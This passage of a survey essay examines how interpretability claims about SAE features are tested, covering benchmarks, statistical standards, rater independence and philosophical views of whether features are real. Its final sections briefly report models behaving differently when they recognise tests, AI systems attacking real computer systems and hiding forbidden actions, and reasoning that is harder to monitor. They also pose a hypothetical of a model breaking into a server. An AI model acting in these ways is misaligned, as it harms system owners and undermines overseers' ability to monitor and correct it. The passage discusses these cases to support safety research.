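In the variable track, the best method was distributed alignment search, which trains directions to fit the proposed variable. SAE latents did no better than plain activations, whereas in SAEBench's sparse probing test every SAE beat a probe on the same number of plain activations. Both results may be right, because sparse probing tests whether a few latents are enough to detect a concept, while the variable track tests whether changing a feature has the predicted effect. SAE latents could be better than plain activations for detecting a concept without being better for changing it.

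### Standards for individual claims

A benchmark can show that one method usually works better than another, but a reader still has to decide whether a particular claim has enough support. Several proposals from 2026 address this.

*Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* proposes that researchers first consider how far a result depends on the way they measured it. They should then ask whether a neuron, a direction or a circuit is the right unit to study, whether the network uses the information that unit contains, what function the unit serves, how it interacts with other parts, and what stays the same in other models or training runs. An example from zebra finches shows why an effect on behaviour doesn't establish a function. Suddenly silencing one brain region stops a finch from singing properly, but the song recovers after permanent damage to the same region. The sudden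 silencing impaired the song by disrupting other regions downstream. These questions help researchers find gaps in an argument, but they don't set a threshold for accepting a claim.

*Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (2026) argues that ordinary benchmarks measure what a model does but not how or why, and that interpretability could fill this gap if its claims were falsifiable, reproducible and able to predict new behaviour. It then rates four kinds of method.

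| Method | Falsifiable | Reproducible | Predictive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse autoencoders | Maybe | No | Maybe |
| Networks built around named concepts | Yes | Maybe | No |
| Attention maps | No | No | No |
| Probes | Maybe | Yes | Maybe |

None of the four meets all the standards, but a single grade is crude. A plain "no" for reproducibility is too strict for the many latents that recurred in Gerasimov and colleagues' runs.

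Wilam (2026), in *Calibrated concept profiles*, sets a standard for measuring how neurons respond to a concept. A researcher must state which population of inputs the measurement covers, give its unit, show that the result comes from the model and not from the inputs or the arithmetic, and report the smallest change it can detect between stages of training. To measure the response to Python's "for" loops, Wilam generates real loops (set A), the word "for" in other places, such as comments (set B), and ordinary code (set C). The measurement for each neuron is

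profile = (mean on A − mean on B) / spread on C

If a neuron's activation averages 4.5 on real loops and 3.5 on the word elsewhere (set B), and has a standard deviation of 0.5 on ordinary code, its profile value is (4.5 − 3.5) / 0.5 = 2. Subtracting the set B average removes the neuron's response to the word itself.

Wilam then draws the prompts again and uses the distance the whole profile moves as a unit of noise. Two checks can invalidate the measurement. For instance, researchers should not interpret the real profile if shuffling the labels of sets A and B produces one about as large. Seven more checks identify limits on the measurement's use. In one, changing the mix of surrounding code moved profiles by a median of 2.34 noise units. Two laboratories with different mixes would therefore report different profiles for the same model, so they must publish the mix.

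### How much data a claim needs

*The price of knowing how a network computes* calculates how many interventions a claim requires:

number of interventions ≥ ln(1/α) / D

Here α is the accepted risk of asserting a false claim, and D is the average evidence one intervention provides against the closest alternative in which the claim is false. If D is 0, no amount of data can establish the claim.

Suppose a researcher claims that patching a certain feature changes the answer as predicted in more than 90% of cases, and accepts a 5% risk of error. For a success rate p and a threshold c,

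D = p ln(p/c) + (1 − p) ln((1 − p)/(1 − c))

If the true rate is 95%, D is about 0.0167, and the researcher needs at least 180 interventions on average. If the true rate is 91%, D is about 0.00057, and the minimum is about 5,200. The claim is true in both cases, but establishing it takes nearly thirty times as many interventions in the second.

Many interpretability experiments use far fewer prompts. When the study estimated success rates from 100 prompts, it accepted false claims close to the threshold 38% of the time, partly because it compared many candidate circuits on the same prompts and the top-scoring one was often ahead only by chance. With enough interventions, the study certified 220 of 223 claims about circuits in seven language models, and about nine in ten needed as many interventions as the researchers had predicted. The guarantee covers the success rate on the kind of prompt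 tested, not whether "French" or "deception" is the right name for what the researcher patched.

### One claim through the checklist

The mechanistic-validity checklist also covers the name given to a feature. It has 27 criteria, drawn from philosophy of science, neuroscience, pharmacology, measurement theory and interpretability itself. *Case Study* applies it to SAE features as a class and rates the evidence as weak in all five areas. Its overall verdict ranges from "proposed", the lowest level, to "causally suggestive" for the strongest features. The main gaps are in showing that the same features appear in a second training run and with a different method, and in ruling out other labels.

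One of the strongest claims is that a single latent in Claude 3 Sonnet represents the Golden Gate Bridge. The table phrases some of the criteria as questions.

| Question | Evidence for this latent |
|---|---|
| Does its direction promote words related to the bridge? | Yes |
| Does raising it make the model write about the bridge? | Yes, at 10 times its maximum |
| Does it do so at normal values? | Unknown |
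| Is it inactive on text unrelated to the bridge? | Only at high activations |
| Does changing it leave other abilities intact? | Not measured |
| Would a different method find it? | Not tested |

This claim reaches "causally suggestive" at best. To reach a higher level, researchers would have to state in advance what result would refute it, including the measure, the threshold and the test data. For example, they could ask the model 500 travel questions that don't mention bridges, with the latent set to a value typical of text about the bridge. The claim would fail unless this raised the share of answers mentioning the bridge by at least 10 percentage points more than an equally large change to randomly chosen latents did. The 10-point threshold is arbitrary, but anyone could see whether the claim had passed, although only Anthropic could run the test.

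SAE features as a class rate poorly partly because some tests have not been run. Researchers have filled some of these gaps; Deng and colleagues, for example, tested selectivity. The entries in a completed checklist also need to be verified. For example, *Case Study* describes the output of a latent like this one as incoherent from about 10 times its typical activation, yet the public demonstration ran at 10 times the latent's maximum and was coherent enough to hold conversations.

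### Adoption, and what happens when a score becomes the goal

People who didn't build the benchmarks also use them. Chanin calls SAEBench the de facto standard for evaluating SAEs, and *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025) describes a public competition based on the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark. The 2026 standards have been used much less widely. Wilam demonstrated concept profiles on one small code model, and the team that worked out what certifying claims requires also ran the 223 audits.

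One objection to any fixed metric is that researchers will improve the score instead of what it was meant to measure. This has already happened in SAE research, where for years the main goal was to reconstruct activations with as few active latents as possible. Suppose an SAE has one latent for mammals and one for whatever distinguishes pigs, with perpendicular directions of length 1, and a text about pigs activates each at 1. The sparsity penalty, which is the sum of the activations, is 2. If the pig latent's direction combines both, that latent can give the same reconstruction alone with an activation of only 1.41. The SAE's score improves, but the "mammal" latent no longer responds to pigs. This effect, called feature absorption, can leave a latent for words that start with S inactive on an arbitrary 5% of them.

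*Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* reports that methods with nonlinear steps scored much better in the variable track. These methods may have found better features, or their scores may come from the flexibility that Sutter and colleagues warned about. Running the winning methods on untrained copies of the models would help show which explanation is right.

Using several metrics makes a benchmark harder to game, since a sparse autoencoder that gains on one metric by absorbing features will lose on another. Organisers can also replace metrics or keep some test data secret, although replacing a metric makes new scores harder to compare with old ones. If journals start to require standards for single claims, researchers could game those too, by running the test privately and then announcing a threshold they know the feature passes. Registering the threshold publicly beforehand would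 make this more difficult, as long as researchers also publish the claims that fail.

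## What agreement among researchers establishes

Several laboratories can check the same claim about a feature when they share models, definitions and tests. If they all conclude that a latent represents French, they may agree because it does, because they all made the same mistake, or because they mean different things by the claim.

Researchers can easily misunderstand each other when they talk about features. *What the hell is a representation, anyway?* points out that even *Zoom In* uses "feature" both for parts of a network and for what those parts detect. Two researchers who agree that a network "has a dog feature" may therefore be making different claims, either of which could be true without the other. One may mean that a certain neuron responds to dogs, and the other that the network relies on some visible property of dogs, such as fur.

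### Criticism in public

Karl Popper thought that scientists achieve objectivity by criticising one another, not by each trying to be objective. idiolect's blog post *Popper on scientific objectivity* (2016) quotes him attributing it to "the friendly-hostile co-operation of many scientists". Popper imagined Robinson Crusoe building an observatory on his island and writing careful papers. Crusoe would probably never notice that his reaction time made him late in recording when a star crossed a line in the telescope. Real astronomers discovered this error because different observers recorded different times.

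On this view, agreement matters when researchers have tried to disprove the claim. Reading a latent's label on Neuronpedia and finding it plausible does not test the label, even if a hundred researchers do it. A researcher can test the label by searching for text that fits it but does not activate the latent.

The philosopher Helen Longino argues that data support a hypothesis only together with background assumptions, and that people rarely notice an assumption they all share. In *Science as Social Knowledge* (1990), she therefore asks four things of a scientific community: places to publish criticism, a willingness to change views in response to it, shared standards for judging arguments, and roughly equal intellectual authority among its members. A community that meets all four can still be wrong, but it is more likely to find its errors.

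Interpretability researchers meet these conditions unevenly. They publish criticism quickly, as the replies to Cammarata's essay showed, but for years the field's two communities hardly read each other's work. In the case of the cat-car neuron, researchers shared the assumption that images generated to activate a neuron show what it detects. Cammarata now says that misread evidence of this kind convinced much of the field.

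### How people learn to report what they cannot see

People may be able to agree about features in the way they agree about tables, even though features can seem too remote from observation. In *Empiricism and the Philosophy of Mind* (1956), Sellars tells a story about people who come to agree about inner thoughts, which can seem just as remote. At first they can talk about objects, behaviour and the meanings of words, but they have no concept of an inner thought. Tripodi, in *Revisiting the Myth of Jones*, treats the story as an argument about what such people would need to learn to acquire the concept.

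1. A man named Jones notices that people act intelligently even when they say nothing. He proposes that silent inner episodes, which resemble speech, cause both what people say and what they do.
2. Jones teaches this theory to others. When Tom sees Dick look at the clouds and pick up an umbrella, Tom says that Dick thinks it will rain.
3. Dick learns to apply the theory to himself, using the same evidence.
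4. The others approve when Dick's statements about his thoughts fit his behaviour and correct him when they do not. Eventually Dick can say what he is thinking without first watching what he does.

In Sellars's account, thoughts are at first theoretical entities that people posit to explain behaviour, and people later learn to report them directly. He compares the concept of a thought to that of a positron because both belong from the start to a theory that everyone can use and check. Calling something "theoretical" then describes how people currently know about it, not what kind of thing it is. An interpretability researcher who has looked at thousands of latents may likewise come to see at a glance that the latent for French is active.

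In Sellars's story, Dick learns to report his own thoughts from teachers who correct him based on his behaviour. This training produces consistent reports whether or not the theory behind them is true, and the reports can be only as good as the behavioural evidence used to correct them. Researchers who train a language model to report injected concepts have a better standard, because they know which concepts they injected. Someone who learns to recognise a "deception latent" from other people's labels has a worse one.

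### N-rays

In 1903, the French physicist René Blondlot announced a new kind of radiation, which he called N-rays. They supposedly made a faint spark or a glowing screen slightly brighter. Within a few years, about a hundred scientists had published some 300 papers on N-rays, and some reported that nerves and muscles gave them off.

Observers judged the brightness by eye in a dark room, usually knowing when to expect a change. Blondlot advised them not to look straight at the source and said some people needed practice. Supporters could therefore dismiss anyone who saw nothing as untrained. Several well-known physicists outside France saw nothing.

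The American physicist Robert Wood visited Blondlot's laboratory in 1904. One experiment used an aluminium prism to spread N-rays into a spectrum, and the observer read off the positions of the bright lines. Wood secretly removed the prism in the dark, and the observer kept reporting the lines in the same places. N-rays do not exist, and most physicists lost interest in them after Wood described the test in *Nature*.

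The evidence for N-rays met many of the usual standards, including repeated experiments, trained observers and numerical results. But the observers all relied on the human eye at the limit of its sensitivity, where it is unreliable, and most of them expected the same result. Wood's test worked because he removed the supposed cause of the observation without telling the observer. Researchers can test a feature in the same way by giving a rater another feature's description, or examples from an untrained network, without telling the rater.

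### Seventy teams and one dataset

Disagreement can also be misleading. The Neuroimaging Analysis Replication and Prediction Study examined how much brain imaging results depend on who analyses the data. According to *Statistical inference for same data meta-analysis in neuroimaging multiverse analyzes*, 70 teams received scans of 108 people making decisions about risk and answered the same nine yes-or-no questions about whether activity in a certain brain region was related to a certain part of the task. *HCP Multi-Pipeline* reports that every team processed the data differently.

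Botvinik-Nezer and colleagues published the results in 2020. Between 6% and 84% of the teams answered yes, depending on the question, and on average a fifth of the teams disagreed with the majority.

*Go Figure* argues that people who cite the study usually leave out half of it. Each team first computed a map of how strongly every part of the brain was related to the task, then applied a cut-off to get a yes or a no. A large cluster of teams had strongly correlated maps. If the cut-off is 3.1, a team that gets 3.0 and a team that gets 3.2 give opposite answers, although their measurements are nearly the same. A third team that gets 9 gives the same answer as the second, although its measurement is very different.

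A similar study of features would give many teams the same model and ask, for instance, whether a certain latent represents French. The teams should report their scores as well as their verdicts. It would also help to include questions with known answers. *fNIRS reproducibility varies with data quality, analysis pipelines, and researcher experience*, a later study with another imaging method, had teams test seven hypotheses about the brain's response to sound, two of which already had strong support.

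If all 70 teams had agreed, the result would have been unlikely to come from one team's method of analysis. But their agreement would not have amounted to 70 independent pieces of evidence, because they all analyzed data from the same 108 people, and the result could still have come from something unusual about that group.

### Three raters or one

Independence matters a great deal in interpretability, which *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (2026) describes as still largely qualitative and dependent on human judgement. Suppose a rater endorses 80% of true labels and 30% of false ones, and a label is as likely to be true as false. If n independent raters all endorse it, the probability that it is true is

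P = 0.8ⁿ / (0.8ⁿ + 0.3ⁿ)

Suppose a claim about a feature is equally likely to be true or false, and each rater endorses 80% of true claims and 30% of false ones. If one rater endorses the claim, the probability that it is true is 0.8/1.1, or 73%. If three raters endorse it independently, the probability is 0.512/0.539, or 95%. But if the second and third raters always give the same answer as the first, the probability stays at 73%.

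Real raters are usually in between. The last column of the table is for raters who all give one shared answer half the time and judge independently the other half.

| Raters who all endorse the label | Independent | Share every error | Share one answer half the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73% | 73% | 73% |
| 3 | 95% | 73% | 80% |
| 10 | over 99.9% | 73% | 75% |

In the last column, ten endorsements are weaker evidence than three. Ten independent raters would rarely all endorse even a true label (0.8¹⁰ is about 11%), so when all ten agree, they are probably giving a shared answer rather than judging independently.

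Raters do not have to influence each other to share errors. They may only have seen the same examples. Suppose that for three out of eight false labels, the top examples happen to fit the label perfectly, as BERT's neuron 221 seemed to be about songs in the Quora data. Each rater endorses such a label 80% of the time, just like a true one, and never endorses the other false labels. A single rater then endorses 3/8 × 0.8 = 30% of false labels, as before. Three raters who judge separately all endorse a false label with probability 3/8 × 0.512 = 0.192, which gives

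0.512 / (0.512 + 0.192) = 73%

Adding raters cannot raise this figure, because the error comes from the examples and every rater sees the same ones. If each rater saw a separate set of examples, and whether one set was misleading did not depend on the others, three endorsements would again give 95%. The high agreement between raters described earlier is therefore weak evidence that the examples represent what activates the latent.

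Researchers can estimate how often raters share errors by adding deliberately false labels to the set being rated. If three raters each endorse 30% of the false labels, all three should endorse the same 2.7% if their errors are independent, or the same 30% if they share every error. This check is particularly useful when the raters are language models, which may have learned the same mistakes from similar training data.

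### Robustness

In a 1981 essay, the philosopher of biology William Wimsatt extended the point from raters to methods, calling something robust if people can detect, measure or derive it in several independent ways. An argument that depends on five steps, each 90% likely to be right, has only a 59% chance of being right throughout (0.9⁵ = 0.59). By contrast, a result reached by several separate methods loses its support only if all of them fail.

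The classic example is the evidence for atoms. By 1913, the physicist Jean Perrin could list thirteen ways to work out the number of molecules in a standard amount of a substance. The methods relied on very different phenomena, including the jiggling of tiny grains in water, the blue of the sky and radioactivity, yet they gave similar results. If molecules did not exist, there would be no obvious reason for these numbers to match.

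Wimsatt also gave an example of false robustness. About a dozen mathematical models had suggested that natural selection between groups of animals could rarely matter in evolution. A 1978 review by the biologist Michael Wade found that the models shared simplifying assumptions that worked against such selection, which largely explains why they agreed. Many assumed, for example, that migrants from all groups mix in one common pool before they found new groups, which removes most of the differences between groups that selection could act on.

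An SAE latent, a linear probe and a difference between averages could agree about how a network represents French because all three describe a property by a direction and usually start from the same activations. If the network stored a property along a curve, as some networks do with days of the week, all three might give the same incomplete picture. The weights are a more independent source of evidence, which is one reason the case for curve detectors in image models is so strong.

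Wimsatt advised researchers to find out where agreement stops and why. If a latent and a probe agree on newspaper articles but not on poetry, the poems on which they differ may show what each responds to.

### Features as things to be discovered

A French latent might pass every test described so far, and people could still disagree about whether the feature is real. In *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Kola Ayonrinde and Louis Jaburi compare features to subatomic particles, which physicists posited to explain what they could see. On this view, a trained network contains an explanation of its own behaviour, and researchers can get that explanation right or wrong.

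Ayonrinde and Jaburi distinguish behaviourally faithful explanations, which give the same outputs as the network, from explanatorily faithful ones, which must also match the network's intermediate activations at each layer. For example, one explanation of a network that adds two-digit numbers might be that it looks up each sum in a table, and another that it adds the digits and carries the one. Both predict the same outputs, but they imply different intermediate steps, so at most one of them can be explanatorily faithful.

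The definition is attractive because it specifies what an explanation must match to be true, but it is hard to apply. A researcher first has to decide which activations would count as "carrying the one", and Sutter and colleagues showed that a flexible enough translation can match almost any algorithm to almost any network. A complete copy of the network would also match every activation while explaining nothing. Ayonrinde and Jaburi therefore require explanations to be shorter than the data and also to help people understand the data, which a zip file does not do. They acknowledge that their programme depends on a conjecture they call the Principle of Explanatory Optimism, which holds that humans can understand the algorithms networks use to handle new data.

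*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* is sceptical that there is one true explanation, and gives two possible reasons why several may fit. If the data are too limited to distinguish between them, researchers can restrict the kinds of explanation they allow. If the network contains several mechanisms, each sufficient for the behaviour, researchers need more precise interventions. A realist can answer that, in the second case, the mechanisms are all real and a complete explanation should include every one.

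Scientific realists argue, as the philosopher Hilary Putnam put it, that the success of science would be a miracle if its theories were not at least roughly true. Their opponents point to successful theories that turned out to be false, such as Laplace's caloric theory of gases. *Bridging Philosophy and Machine Learning* (2025) describes a compromise called structural realism, which holds that scientists should believe in the mathematical structure that survives when theories change and be more cautious about the entities. For example, Laplace's equation survived after scientists abandoned caloric. Gerasimov and colleagues' unstable latents fit this pattern, since the individual directions changed between runs while the subspace they lay in stayed nearly the same.

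### What researchers can use is real

Ian Hacking proposed a different test for whether particles are real, writing that "if you can spray them then they are real". Sidzińska's *A Pragmatist Interpretation and Defense of Entity Realism* explains that Hacking believed in some of the entities scientists posit without believing that the theories about them are true. Electrons convinced him because physicists used them as tools to study other things. For example, a device called PEGGY II fired electrons at a target so that physicists could study a weak force between particles. Hacking argued that the device would keep working even if physicists had to revise their theory of electrons.

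The Golden Gate Bridge experiment does not quite meet Hacking's standard, although steering looks like an ideal case. The researchers changed the latent to find out whether they had understood it, whereas Hacking's physicists already took electrons for granted and used them to investigate something else. Researchers have used a few features in that way. Che and Li used a refusal direction to check that their experiment could detect an effect at all, and other researchers removed a refusal direction from Gemma to find out whether refusal was hiding the model's ability to report injected concepts.

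Of the objections Sidzińska lists, the most serious for features is that people can also manipulate things that are not real. Transistor designers, for example, control "holes", which move through a crystal like positive particles but are places where electrons are missing. The problem is worse in neural networks because researchers can add any direction, including a random one, and a large enough change nearly always affects the output. In the patching illusion described earlier, a direction had the predicted effect even though the network never used it.

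In the case of electrons, Sidzińska replies that manipulation doesn't need a precise theory and that everyday technology offers many more examples of manipulation. For features, a stricter version of Hacking's test would be more useful. A feature would pass if several laboratories could rely on it, at values it takes on ordinary inputs, to get predictable results in experiments about other things. Failing this test would not show that a feature is unreal. Sidzińska treats manipulation as sufficient for reality but not necessary, and astronomers believe in stars they cannot manipulate.

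### Believing only what can be checked

Bas van Fraassen's constructive empiricism, from *The Scientific Image* (1980), requires less belief. On this view, scientists should want theories that are right about everything observable, but they can use a theory and rely on its predictions without believing its claims about the unobservable. By "observable", he means what a person in the right place could perceive without instruments. Jupiter's moons are observable because a traveller could go and look at them, but electrons are not.

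Activations fit awkwardly into this scheme. Nobody perceives them in a computer chip, but a network is a mathematical function, so a person with enough time could calculate them by hand. A constructive empiricist could reasonably count activations among the things a theory must describe correctly, and be cautious only about what they represent. Such a person could say that "this latent stands for French" summarises the recorded activations and the results of interventions very well, without taking a position on whether it is true.

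The best argument for this position is that the stronger claim carries a greater risk of error with no more evidence to support it. If two accounts of a network predict the same results for every possible experiment, no experiment can provide evidence for one over the other. Méloux and colleagues found thousands of interpretations of one tiny network, so the risk of believing the wrong one is real.

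Critics reply that the line between the observable and the unobservable is arbitrary. People see through windows, glasses, magnifying lenses and microscopes, and it is hard to say where seeing stops. Sellars's story illustrates the same difficulty, since people in it learn to report what they once only inferred. Van Fraassen accepts that the line is vague but points out that vague words still have clear cases.

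Van Fraassen also answers Putnam by arguing that successful theories are common because scientists have discarded the others, just as the surviving mice are the ones that run from cats. This explains why the surviving theories fit the old tests, but it explains less well why one of them would pass a new kind of test, as when a latent's label, which researchers based on text, correctly predicts the effect of steering.

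### Real patterns

Daniel Dennett's essay *Real Patterns* (1991) argues that a pattern exists in data if some description of the data is shorter than a list of every item. The description may allow for errors as long as it lists the exceptions. Dennett's main example is the Game of Life, a grid of cells that turn on and off by a few simple rules. Some groups of cells, called "gliders", seem to travel across the grid. The rules cover only individual cells, but anyone who ignores the gliders has to do far more work to predict what happens.

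The same idea applies to a latent that is active in 1,000 of 100,000 passages. Someone who already has the passages needs about 8,080 bits to learn which ones activate it, with the most efficient code based only on how rare activation is. Suppose the label "French" fits 1,000 passages, 950 of which activate the latent, and misses the other 50 that activate it. Sending the label takes a few dozen bits and correcting its errors takes about 910, roughly a ninth as many in total. A label with no connection to the latent would save nothing. By this standard, the pattern "active on French" is real, and it would remain real if a second label, such as "accented letters", also saved bits.

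Dennett's view explains how two researchers can describe one network differently without either being wrong. Allowing several good summaries is also its main weakness, because they may not satisfy someone who wants to know what the network is doing. A summary can also be efficient without describing anything the network learned in training, since the latents of an untrained network often have accurate labels too.

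*You Can't Fight in Here! This is BBS!* (2026) applies Dennett's idea to grammar in language models and in people. It argues that linguistic structure can be real even if no single circuit in a brain or a network corresponds to it. It also discusses whether such patterns are in the language or in the head, a question raised by two critics, Nefdt and Ladyman. The same question arises for features. A latent may track French because the network has some concept of French, or only because French text is regular enough that almost any way of summarising the activations would pick it out. Williams and colleagues raise a similar doubt about whether language models represent real objects and causes or only patterns in how people use words.

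### Whether a list of features would be complete

A person can accept that many features are real and still doubt that a network consists of them. Lewis Smith, who works on interpretability at Google DeepMind, thinks there is good evidence that networks represent many properties as directions. But Smith criticizes the stronger claim that a large enough catalogue of such directions, each with a simple meaning, would describe everything a network does, and calls this claim the strong feature hypothesis.

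One of Smith's objections is that the world may not divide into simple concepts. "Dog" could be one concept or a combination of breeds, and a bigger SAE can always split it further. Suppose a network represents coloured shapes with three directions for colour and three for shape. An SAE with enough latents could learn a separate latent for each of the nine combinations, such as "red triangle". With a hundred colours and a hundred shapes, it could learn 10,000 latents where the network has only 200 directions. The longer list would be less informative because it would hide that colour and shape vary separately.

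Smith also argues that some variables have no meaning outside the computation. A program that repeats a step ten times needs a counter, but the counter matches nothing in the input or output. A researcher who looked only at the texts that activate a feature like this counter would probably call it uninterpretable. Other features seem to play different roles in different contexts. Smith found latents that marked singular and plural in one circuit, although the examples in general text that activated them most strongly suggested something narrower.

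Finally, a system may know something without representing it anywhere in particular, a possibility Smith takes from another of Dennett's essays. A chess program may prefer one move because it has searched thousands of continuations. The preference is real and the program acts on it, but no part of the program has to contain the reason. If a language model could pursue a goal this way, a researcher might read every entry in a perfect catalogue without finding the goal.

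Supporters of feature catalogues can reply that current language models may not search the way chess programs do, and that researchers have found directions that correspond to many important properties. Smith agrees with the second point and still works on features. The disagreement matters most for claims that a network lacks something. No list of harmless features shows that a network cannot deceive, although one well-tested deception feature is enough to show that it can represent deception.

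### When usefulness is enough

Many researchers now prefer to judge a method by what it helps them do. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025), Neel Nanda, Smith and six colleagues describe how Google DeepMind's team moved from ambitious reverse-engineering to solving specific safety problems and measuring the results. In his talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda discusses research on models that behave differently when they recognise a test. Subtracting the activations on one prompt from those on another worked there, while attempts at near-complete understanding had contributed almost nothing.

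Anthropic's team made a similar change. In *Interpretability team priorities update* (3 December 2026), Lindsey writes that the team used to aim mainly to understand networks fully by breaking them into interpretable parts. It now gives priority to research that could help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, and it also studies how models think at other levels of description. Part of the reason is that models write down less of their reasoning. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. Another reason is that AI systems, including Claude, have attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions, and investigators need to find out why.

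The case for this approach is that researchers can measure usefulness without first agreeing on what a feature is. A monitor built on a direction is worth having if it catches more misbehaviour than one that uses only the model's output, whether or not the direction is a real feature of the network. Researchers can also compare the monitor with simple alternatives such as prompts and linear probes, which they would have no reason to do if they were only debating whether features are real. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* also takes this approach, and treats explanations as models to be judged by how well they support prediction and control.

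But some uses depend on the explanation being true. Suppose a model breaks into a real company's server during a test, and investigators find that a latent labelled "fictional scenario" was active. They conclude that the model treated the server as imaginary, and the developer trains the next version to recognise real servers. If the latent actually responds to the format of test instructions, the label may still be useful for flagging similar incidents, because a monitor only needs to track something that occurs with misbehaviour. But the new training will do little to prevent them, because it doesn't change what causes them.
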